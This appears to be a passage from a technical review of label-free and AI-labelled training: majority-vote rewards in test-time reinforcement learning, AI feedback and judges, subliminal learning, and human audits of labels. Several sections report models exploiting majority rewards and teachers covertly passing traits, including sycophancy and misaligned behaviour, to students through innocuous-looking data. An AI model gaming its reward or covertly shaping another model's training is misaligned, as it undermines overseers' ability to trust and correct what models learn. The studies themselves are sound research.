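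Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked accuracy on each problem while three models trained on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. Accuracy dropped on 21.6% of the problems, all of which the models could initially solve, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch. Comparing these figures probably exaggerates the harm, because the 0.7% does not seem to include problems that went from sometimes right to always right.

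The damage varied between models. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy on 53.8% of problems, Qwen2.5-7B on 13.8% and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%. Qwen3-4B already solved about three quarters of the problems reliably, so its majority answer was usually right. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because its gains on other problems outweighed these losses.

Lin and colleagues also tracked the votes on the problems that Llama got worse at or never solved. The correct answer won almost 58% of these votes at the start of training but almost none in the final third. They call the period before this loss the extinction window. It ends when the majority answers stop changing between steps, which a pipeline can detect without an answer key.

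Their fix, TTRL-Guard, lowers the rewards while a question's majority answer keeps changing and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on questions where the vote was once contested but has since settled. Compared with plain TTRL, it raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems on which Llama got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The method cannot distinguish a settled answer that is right from one that is wrong.

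### When exploration prevents collapse

Exploration means any addition to the reward or training objective that keeps a model's answers varied. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong it must be to prevent collapse. In their simplest case, a question has n possible answers, and the reward for an answer is the probability that another response gives the same answer. Exploration pulls the model, with strength c, towards giving every answer the same probability.

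If c is below 1/n, the model almost always comes to strongly favour one answer. If c is above n / (4(n − 1)), its answers always spread out evenly. For ten answers, these limits are 0.10 and 0.28. Between them, the outcome depends on where training starts. If the leading answer has a probability of 15% and the other nine are equally likely, c must exceed 0.14 to prevent collapse. If the leading answer has already reached 30%, c must exceed 0.23. Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration early in training.

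The limits are different for TTRL's majority reward, which Hwang and Hwang combined with a bonus for rare answers:

bonus = −c × ln(share of responses that give the answer).

If seven of eight responses agree, each of the seven gets a reward of 1 + c × ln(8/7), and the eighth gets c × ln(8). The rare answer gets the larger reward if c is greater than 1 / ln(7), or about 0.51. This threshold applies if the training program adds the bonus before GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. The division enlarges the majority reward, so a bonus added afterwards has to be about three times as large to have the same effect.

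Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the most frequent answer was initially wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the answers were the same. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed after 200 steps. Adding a bonus with c = 0.6 before the division cut this to 2% or less in all six runs. With the same bonus added after the division, 62% to 77% collapsed.

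Adding the bonus to TTRL prevented collapse but removed most of the gain in accuracy. Single answers were right 35.4% of the time before training, 48.1% after plain TTRL and 36.5% after TTRL with the bonus. With the bonus, however, 71.0% of problems still had at least one correct answer among 32 responses, compared with 56.1% after plain TTRL.

Those correct answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 responses, accuracy was 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% for the model trained without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single question, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes which answer is most probable, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but cannot make it the majority answer. Raising the randomness of sampling only changes how quickly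 the model collapses.

### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

Zuo and colleagues offered one explanation for TTRL's success, which they called the "lucky hit". If the pseudo-label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets no reward. Suppose the pseudo-label is a wrong answer shared by six of 32 responses, while 24 give other wrong answers and two are correct. Those 24 correctly get no reward, so 75% of the rewards are accurate.

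But all six positive rewards go to wrong responses. The average reward is also low, so GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of 2.1, more than twice that in the example with 18 matching responses. So a high share of accurate rewards does not show that training is pushing the model towards correct answers. Shen and colleagues checked the rewards as a small model trained on MATH-500. About 94% were accurate at both the start and the end, but in the last stage, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers.

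Wilson and colleagues give a stronger explanation, based on effects across many questions. Each training step in their main experiment combines 256 questions into one update of the model's parameters. They estimate that a question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that same question. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own question, and wrong pseudo-labels do serious harm only if many of them push the model in the same direction.

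If 100 wrong labels each produce an update of size 1, and the updates point in unrelated directions, their combined size is only about 10, the square root of 100. If they all point in the same direction, it is 100. Useful updates tend to share a direction because skills such as careful algebra help with many problems.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that majority rewards and true rewards would produce from the same responses. They measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they oppose each other. After correcting for the limited number of questions, they estimated cosines between 1.00 and 1.01 for five models at the start of training. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. They then introduced errors into the true rewards for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B.

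| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, some flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, some flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones. It produced as many errors as random flipping at the 20.4% level, but its errors all trained the model to favor short responses, whether or not they were correct. The similarity of the errors therefore matters more than their number.

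Training confirmed that a model can improve on questions with wrong majority labels by learning from other questions. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, with rewards for matching its own majority answer, its majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66. It lost the correct majority on only 4.4% of the problems where it had started with one.

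True rewards still led to a better model. On all of MATH-500, majority rewards raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from true rewards. But the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on true rewards. Training on majority rewards mainly taught the model to give more consistently the answer it already gave most often.

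The comparison of directions also leaves out questions where the responses were all right or all wrong, because true rewards produce no update there. When all the responses are wrong, the majority vote can still reward a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 20 steps, and found that errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The results therefore don't rule out a collapse after hundreds of steps.

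*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* suggests how such a collapse can start. It cites experiments in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led models to exploit the reward. Every problem reinforces a habit that affects all answers, such as a preference for a particular number. Using more problems therefore helps cancel mistakes specific to one question but strengthens shared habits. Blocking one shared habit did not preserve accuracy, because another took its place.

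Majority rewards are most likely to track true ones when runs are short, the questions are varied, the correct answer is already the model's most common answer to most of them, and the remaining mistakes have little in common. The labels also need to come from the current model. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the initial model were nearly as accurate but produced much less of the useful update.

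### Replacing noisy labels with the majority answer

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes online label refinement (OLR) for datasets in which some labels are wrong. OLR starts by training a model on the existing labels and later replaces some of them with the model's majority answer. The method relies on the observation that, early in training, a model gets better even at questions with wrong labels, because it learns from the correctly labelled ones.

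After a few passes through the data, OLR applies two tests to each question. The share of responses that give the majority answer must have risen over time, and the current majority answer must be the one that has most often won the vote so far. Suppose the majority's share over five passes is 30%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 60%. A straight line fitted to these figures rises by 7.5 points per pass, which is above the 5-point threshold that worked best in most settings. OLR would then replace the label if the current majority answer had also won most often.

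Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems after making some of the labels wrong. In one version, the wrong labels were strings the model was unlikely to produce, so it was almost never rewarded for matching them. In the other, they were wrong answers the model itself had given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Wrong labels | Unlikely strings, without OLR | Unlikely strings, with OLR | Model's own errors, without OLR | Model's own errors, with OLR |
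|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR improved the average at every level. When half the labels were the model's own errors, the majority answer was correct on more than 90% of the questions OLR selected and on less than 70% of the others. Dropping either test made the selection about 20% less accurate. OLR did better when 50% of the labels were the model's own errors than when 30% were, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

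The model scored 24.8% before training and 36.9% after TTRL, which ignores the labels. So if half the labels are wrong, combining them with the majority vote is better than discarding them. But if 90% are wrong in ways the model finds plausible, TTRL does much better than OLR. TTRL also did better on three benchmarks outside mathematics when half the labels were the model's own errors, scoring 57.7% against OLR's 53.9%.

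OLR's tests do not directly measure whether an answer is correct. In the example with 18 matching responses, the wrong answer gains share with every update and wins every vote, so it would pass both tests. OLR depends on the correctly labelled questions to make right answers more popular before it starts replacing labels. This is risky for a dataset labelled by a similar model, because the wrong labels are likely to be answers that the trained model is also prone to give.

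### Adding a tool or a trained corrector

Liao and colleagues weight the vote using evidence from outside it. A language model turns the calculation in each response into a short program, and a Python interpreter runs it. If the program's result matches the response's answer, the response gets extra weight, counting as five votes in most of their experiments.

Suppose five of the ten correct responses in the earlier example pass, along with one of the 18 wrong ones. The correct answer then gets 5 × 5 + 5 = 30 votes and the most common wrong answer gets 5 + 17 = 22, so the pseudo-label becomes correct.

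| Model and benchmark | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with tool-verified voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 28.6 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 17.1 |

Tool-verified voting beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of models and benchmarks. The gains were largest on AIME, but that benchmark has only 30 questions, so five points is one and a half questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME using tool-verified voting with 16 responses per question, which took 60% fewer tokens than plain TTRL with 64 responses.

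The checks are unreliable because a model has to write the programs. They classified only about 73% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses correctly, and discarding every response that failed worked less well than giving extra weight to those that passed. When a very small model with poor coding ability wrote the programs, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain voting. In the main experiments, the programs came from a different model than the one being trained. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote its own, it scored only 16.7% on AIME, so most of its gain depended on the other model. For Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, programs they wrote themselves worked almost as well.

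The tool helped most on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. A solver can check proposed solutions to these puzzles exactly. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% with the solver's help.

TRUER, Shen and colleagues' method, uses a corrector instead of a tool. The corrector is a language model trained on a small set of questions with known answers, with extra weight on popular wrong answers and unpopular correct ones. It reads a response that gives the majority answer and scores it from 0 to 9. A score of at least 5 confirms the pseudo-label. If the score is lower, the corrector checks the second most frequent answer, and if it rejects that too, no response earns a reward. The corrector stays fixed while the main model trains on new questions.

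When Llama-3.1-8B trained on MATH-500 problems, 28.6% of the positive rewards went to wrong answers with plain TTRL, compared with 2.8% with TRUER. After training, the model produced at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on 67.0% of the problems with plain TTRL, 85.9% with TRUER, and 91.6% when it had trained on true answers.

TRUER had higher single-answer accuracy than plain TTRL in all nine configurations tested, but the gain varied. Over three runs of Qwen3-1.7B on 40 AMC problems, average accuracy was 55.4% with TTRL, 60.0% with TRUER and 64.7% with training on the true answers. The corrector in these runs had 4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it corrected. With a corrector the same size as the model, the gain was only 1.0 point in a single run, but the two correctors were also trained differently.

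Training the corrector on known answers also helped. On AIME 2024, an untrained corrector lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 19.0%, while the same model raised it to 21.5% after training. For the MATH-500 experiments, Shen and colleagues set aside 130 problems with known answers for the corrector, which is a small number if it then handles a much larger set. But a corrector trained on one kind of question may not work on another, and all nine configurations used mathematics.

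### Majority rewards for questions about pictures

Wei and colleagues (2025) extended majority rewards to vision-language models with a method called MM-UPT. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) cites MM-UPT as evidence that the approach works for complex visual reasoning, but warns that voting can amplify errors when the consensus is weak. The paper's own method therefore rewards a majority answer only if the majority is strong, and penalises answers that are unlikely to be right.

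A strict threshold would not help with many of the mistakes that VLMs make about unusual pictures. Suppose a model is shown a picture of a three-legged dog and asked 32 times how many legs the dog has. It answers "four" 30 times and "three" twice. That majority would pass almost any threshold. Under GRPO, the two correct responses each have an advantage of −3.9, so training strongly discourages them. If all 32 responses are "four", every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

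These mistakes may also be less likely to cancel out than mistakes in mathematics. By Wilson and colleagues' reasoning, a training set with many unusual pictures would reinforce the shared habit of giving the familiar count, instead of producing unrelated errors. On ordinary photographs, the majority would usually be right, but a model that assumed there were four legs would get the same reward as one that counted them. Comparing answers across rotated copies would not distinguish the two models either.

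## Experiments on AI-written feedback and training data

Comparing final answers works only for questions that have one. For summaries, advice and refusals, developers usually collect preferences, which are judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these judgments, a reward model learns to predict them, and the model in training learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model to make the judgments instead. Experiments on RLAIF, and on training one model with text written by another, show that a student model can pick up more than correct answers from its labeller.

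### Replacing human preferences

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to avoid harmful replies without any human labels of harm. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests, and wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the reply that a wise and ethical person would give. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content.
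2. It criticises its answer in the light of a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. This happens four times.
3. A fresh copy of the pretrained model learns from the rewritten answers.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model picks the better one according to another random principle.
5. A reward model learns from these choices and guides reinforcement learning.

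The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied much of the feedback. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both qualities.

The test did not compare the two kinds of label on equal terms. The human labels were collected when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive replies. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained their objections, which put the older models at a disadvantage. Some models trained too much on the AI feedback became overly harsh or added the same reassuring phrases to most of their replies.

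*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback. Google's PaLM 2 provided the AI preference labels, and people judged the trained models against a baseline that had learned from example responses but not from feedback.

| People's judgment | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful reply better than the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
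| Reply harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The first two differences between AI and human feedback could be due to chance. Both methods also produced longer summaries, which people tend to prefer. After an adjustment for length, the win rates for summaries fell to 59% and 61%, so length accounted for more than half of the lead over the baseline.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences on up to 78% of pairs of summaries. Earlier researchers had found that people agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. Comparing these figures may overstate the model's reliability relative to people's, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, and these are probably easier.

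The model's estimated accuracy depends heavily on how accurate the human labels are. If each pair has a better summary and annotators err independently, two annotators who agree 75% of the time are each right about 85% of the time. A model that matches their labels 78% of the time would then be right on about 90% of pairs, more often than a person. But if the confident labels are 95% correct, the same 78% match rate means the model is right on only about 81%. The published figures are not enough to determine whether the model or the annotators made more mistakes.

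### Feedback or better examples

AI feedback may improve a model only because the model giving the feedback is stronger than the one that wrote the earlier training examples. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* by separately varying the teacher, which writes example responses for the student model to imitate, and the critic, which chooses between responses. A common recipe at the time used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic.

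All versions used the same prompts. In versions without feedback, the student imitated the teacher's responses to all of them. In versions with feedback, it imitated the teacher's responses to 10% and learned from the critic's preferences on the other 90%. Each preference pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the student. The student learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

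| Teacher | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | starting point |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | often more than 10 points better |
| GPT-4 | none | as good as the version above, or better |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | little or no better than imitating GPT-4 alone |

If feedback had a large benefit of its own, it should also have improved the models trained on GPT-4's responses. Sharma and colleagues got similar results with Claude in place of GPT-4. They conclude that nearly all the benefit of feedback in the usual method came from using a critic stronger than the teacher.

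A simulation of 100 possible responses illustrates one possible reason. The teacher's responses rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own responses improves the student, but it cannot reinforce excellent responses that the student never produces. Imitating the teacher improves the student more, even though the teacher's responses are not the best available.

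Part of the advantage of imitation in this experiment could come from the grading. GPT-4 served as the critic and also graded the students, and it may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. A student that imitates GPT-4 copies its style more directly than one that learns from its choices. Human graders would be a useful check.

Other results show that a stronger critic is not always necessary. Lee and colleagues had a model give feedback to an identical copy of itself, and people preferred the trained copy's helpful replies to the original's 66% of the time. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language judge with 11 billion parameters that was trained only on material it had generated and judged itself. Its accuracy on one benchmark for judges rose from 38.3% to 53.8%. Neither experiment compared self-generated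 feedback with imitation of a stronger model, which may have worked better.

Training methods have changed too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes judges and GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the majority-vote experiments, as central to current training. GRPO keeps drawing new responses as the student improves, whereas the DPO pairs were fixed in advance. Drawing new responses could relax the limit in the simulation, and Sharma and colleagues expected feedback to help more when the data contain better responses. Their result is strong evidence about the method they tested, but weaker evidence about feedback in general.

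### Judges that favour their own kind

A judge that gives its own responses higher scores than other models' responses may be biased, or its responses may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two explanations with gold judgments, which stand in for the true quality of a response:

self-preference = judge's score for its own responses − gold score for the same responses.

Suppose a judge gives its own responses an average of 8.0 out of 10 and another model's responses 7.0. If the gold score for the judge's own responses is 7.8, the bias is 0.2 points, although comparing the two averages would suggest 1 point. The paper found that the style of the responses and the data used in the judge's later training both affect this bias.

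The bias can extend to other models. If the judge or a related model wrote a student model's training data, the student may score well because it has learned to write like the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found this bias in every judge it tested. The bias was stronger for smaller students and certain types of question, and was especially hard to detect in subjective questions.

Even a moderate bias could change many labels. If a judge chose a related model's response in 60% of comparisons between equally good responses, an unbiased judge would choose differently in about 1,000 of every 10,000. Swapping the order of the responses would not help, because the bias depends on the text and not its position.

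Using a judge from another company removes the most direct link between the two models, but they can still share a style if they learned from the same text or from each other's outputs. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. A judge from another company is therefore worth testing against human judgments before a team relies on it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

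In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model instructed to love owls continued sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more often, although the data contained no mention of animals. The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning.

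Filtering did not prevent the teacher's trait from passing to the student. In one version of the experiment (Nief, Fu and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026), a program removed every response that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The remaining responses were valid answers to the task, so a checker that looked for mistakes would have found none. The teacher's choice among many acceptable numbers carried the trait.

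Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through steering vectors. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and adding a fixed vector to them can push its behaviour in a particular direction. They calculated the teacher's vector as

teacher vector = average activations with the trait instruction − average activations with a neutral instruction.

Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a vector similar to the teacher's. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers, almost all the transfer disappeared. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. The student evidently learned to imitate whatever had shifted the teacher's choice of numbers, and the same shift also changed its answers about animals.

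This also explains why the teacher and student usually need to start from the same base model. Two models can both represent "owl", but in directions that affect their choices of numbers differently. Blank and colleagues found that a model's trait vector helped it predict numbers from a teacher built on the same model, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. When they tested two differently trained versions of OLMo, each version's vectors helped predict the other's numbers, so the models may not need to be exact copies.

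The effect is fragile even when the base model is the same. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when this set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation. One student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and in 50.4% afterward when the test used the same system prompt as training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%.

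Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights. But the original experiments included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, whose training procedure is not public, so the findings on open models do not show that every commercial training method is safe.

### A shift in how a model represents pictures

A vision-language model can acquire a trait from text and carry it over to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on number sequences from teacher models instructed to love an animal, colour, pattern or other visual subject. The training included no pictures and left the image encoder unchanged.

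They then compared how the models represented 160 unrelated pictures before and after training. If the teacher loved cats, for example, they measured how far the student's representations had moved towards those of cat photographs. A shift of 100% would equal the distance between the representations of other animal photographs and those of cat photographs. In 53 of 56 students, the representations moved towards the teacher's subject, by an average of 5.4% for animals and colours and 23.8% for patterns. With 10,000 training sequences instead of 100,000, the average for animals and colours was 0.8%.

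The students mainly learned the subject rather than the teacher's attitude to it. Students of teachers instructed to hate cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. An instruction meant to discourage a trait could therefore strengthen the associated concept.

An image generator drew the teacher's animal 4 to 9 percentage points more often on the main test prompts when it used the students' text representations. Colours and art styles in the images hardly changed, although the students' representations of them had shifted. The experiments therefore do not show that a student would miscount objects or misread a photograph.

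Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from the change in its weights, without seeing the training data. This is useful because a person can't tell what the trait is by reading the numbers in that data.

### Scores and selection as carriers

A judge can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In an experiment by Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, a neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge built on the same model scored each sequence by how much more probable it became when the judge had an instruction to love a certain animal:

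score = ln(probability with the instruction) − ln(probability without it).

The highest-scoring sequence became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response. After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. When the researchers swapped the labels, it was 7.9 points lower than the control's. The paper adds the two changes and compares the total, 13.3, with the 6.5-point change from training on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher. The like-for-like comparison is 5.5 with 6.5, so the labels had the smaller effect for cats, though they had the larger one for lions.

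This scoring rule isolates the trait by subtracting the neutral judge's score. An ordinary judge's scores would mostly reflect other things, which might obscure the trait. Kim and Choi therefore used the judge's full score, the probability it assigned to each text, as the reward in GRPO. They trained pairs of small students that differed only in which animal their judge favoured. The students wrote numbers or invented syllables and never received any text from the judge.

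Of 48 combinations of model, judge and animals, two failed an initial check and 17 showed clear transfer. The typical effect was small, changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several combinations, the animals the students named hardly changed. In further tests, however, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers affected the students' answers. When Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' rewards, the transfer disappeared.

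No transfer was detected when the judge came from another model family, which supports the limit found with training text. But a trait can cross between families if a model selects examples from existing preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method that scores each pair of responses by how much a trait instruction strengthens a teacher model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. If the instruction raises the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's from 2 to 6, the score is ln 6 − ln 2, or about 1.1.

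Training on the selected pairs increased sycophancy or misaligned behaviour in the teacher and in four unrelated models, compared with training on random pairs. This is likely because the pairs were ordinary text, in which different models can recognise some of the same patterns, whereas number sequences carry traces specific to one model.

An agreement filter also selects training data. Even if it keeps only correct labels, it can favour certain subjects, phrasings or kinds of question. The experiment deliberately selected data for a trait, so it does not show that an ordinary filter has the same effect. But it found that changing the student's model family does not generally protect against the effect.

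### From preferences to factual labels

The practical case for AI feedback is strong. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that labelling with a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Bai and colleagues could change a principle and have the model relabel everything, whereas a project using human labels would have to collect new judgments from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the method has since spread from preference labels to evaluation and to rewards based on written criteria.

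Models are not always consistent. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. Averaging the verdicts from both orders reduces this bias. Averaging several reasoned verdicts, a form of self-consistency, lowered agreement with people. Human annotators are also inconsistent, and they rewarded evasive replies when their instructions led them to. A fair comparison would measure both kinds of labeller against careful expert judgments instead of treating ordinary human labels as correct.

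Researchers can also combine human and AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI preferences as a cheap but possibly biased substitute for human ones and cites methods that use a small sample of human preferences to correct a large sample of AI preferences. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from simply pooling the two.

A model's success at predicting human preferences is weak evidence that its factual labels are accurate. If people disagree with each other about a quarter of the time, a model that matches 78% of their choices may be a good substitute for another annotator, but if only 78% of its object counts are correct, more than one in five is wrong. Self-preference should matter less for short factual answers, because a program that checks whether "three" matches "3" doesn't evaluate style. A judge that rates captions or explanations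 can still favour a particular style.

A short answer also leaves less room for subliminal learning. If a picture shows three crates and the label must be a digit, a correct labeller can only write "3". It has much more freedom when it chooses the question, words a caption or explains its reasoning. Comparing final answers checks none of these, so the text around a correct label can still carry a trait.

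Lin and colleagues trained a vision-language model to judge answers using the majority answers from its own responses. For each question with a short answer, the model sampled 16 responses and kept the most frequent answer if it appeared at least five times. It then learned to prefer that answer to a randomly chosen different one. On two relevant parts of the benchmarks, this worked 8.6% and 9.5% better on average than using the dataset's answer key to choose the preferred answer. One reason is that the majority method kept more training data. Its performance fell when its training set was cut to the size of the answer-key set.

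A wrong majority answer does less harm in a preference pair than as a factual label. Suppose the majority answer is correct on 60% of questions, and when it is wrong, the other answer in the pair is correct a quarter of the time. If the majority answers were used as labels, 40% of the labels would be wrong. If they were used as the preferred answers in pairs, only 10% of the pairs would rank a wrong answer above a correct one, and in another 30% both answers would be wrong.

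## Checks that use information from outside the models

An agreement filter keeps a wrong label whenever all its models agree on it. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes mistakes about objects in pictures that even the newest models tested repeat each time they answer. On 600 questions about where to click on a screen, a vote among three different models missed the target about as often as a vote among three answers from one model. Detecting such errors requires evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the picture, such as a person's answer or the code that drew a chart.

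### Human audits of labels the models agreed on

Teams often ask people to check only disputed labels. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know Calibration, Cascading, and Cleaning*, used two image classifiers to flag suspect labels in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and had people check 1,000 of the flagged images. Among those that an established method had missed, about two thirds had faulty labels. This shows how often a flag is right, but it doesn't cover wrong labels that the classifiers agree with. To find those, people must also check items that were not flagged.

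In the simplest audit, people label a random sample of the kept items without seeing the models' answers. If a share p of the kept labels is wrong, the chance that n sampled labels are all correct is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So if the audit finds no errors in 300 labels, the error rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

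| Labels checked | Highest likely error rate if none is wrong | Likely range if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.1% to 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.8% to 6.5% |

The size of the dataset hardly affects these figures, so the same 300 checks are enough for 20,000 labels or a million. At two minutes each, they take ten hours.

A dataset can have a low overall error rate and still contain a small group of labels that are nearly all wrong. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven volunteers review all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents, which took about two years. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The collection includes 494 pages with the phrase "image not available", most of them labelled as advertisements. The reviewers decided that these pages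 fit none of the categories, but all 45 classifiers trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement. A random sample of 300 documents would have a 69% chance of containing none of the 494 pages.

A stratified audit makes such groups easier to find. It divides the labels into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by size:

error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all labels × error rate in its sample).

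*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) used this method on 12,726 labels about product listings, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Seven models with three prompts each voted on every label, for $290.50 in total. An expert decided the 1,416 cases where the majority contradicted the label, and the pipeline accepted the other 11,310. The expert then audited 400 of the accepted labels, overturning none of the 100 with unanimous votes and 12 of the 300 with split votes. Labels with unanimous votes made up 40.8% of the accepted labels but only 25% of the audit, so the estimated error rate for all accepted labels is 0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4% = 2.4%, rather than the unweighted 12/400 = 3%.

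The audit found no errors in 100 unanimous labels, but that result is consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, or about 136 wrong labels in that group. The published estimate is that 97.9% of labels in the whole dataset are correct, with an interval from 96.7% to 99.0%. That interval doesn't account for the uncertainty about the unanimous labels.

The expert also saw the majority's answer before judging it. A second expert relabelled the 400 items without seeing the earlier answers, but the published results conflict. In them, the second expert overturned five labels and the two experts disagreed on five items. If the first overturned 12 and the second only five, they must have disagreed on at least seven.

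Grouping labels by how strongly the models agree does not separate shared errors from correct answers, so an audit should also group them by content, such as the type of question, the object and the answer. In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026), a person listened to clips without seeing the transcript or the model's output. When both models had identified the speaker as the teacher, they were right 96.5% of the time. When both had identified a student, they were wrong for 56.5% of the audited time, because the teacher was speaking or nobody was.

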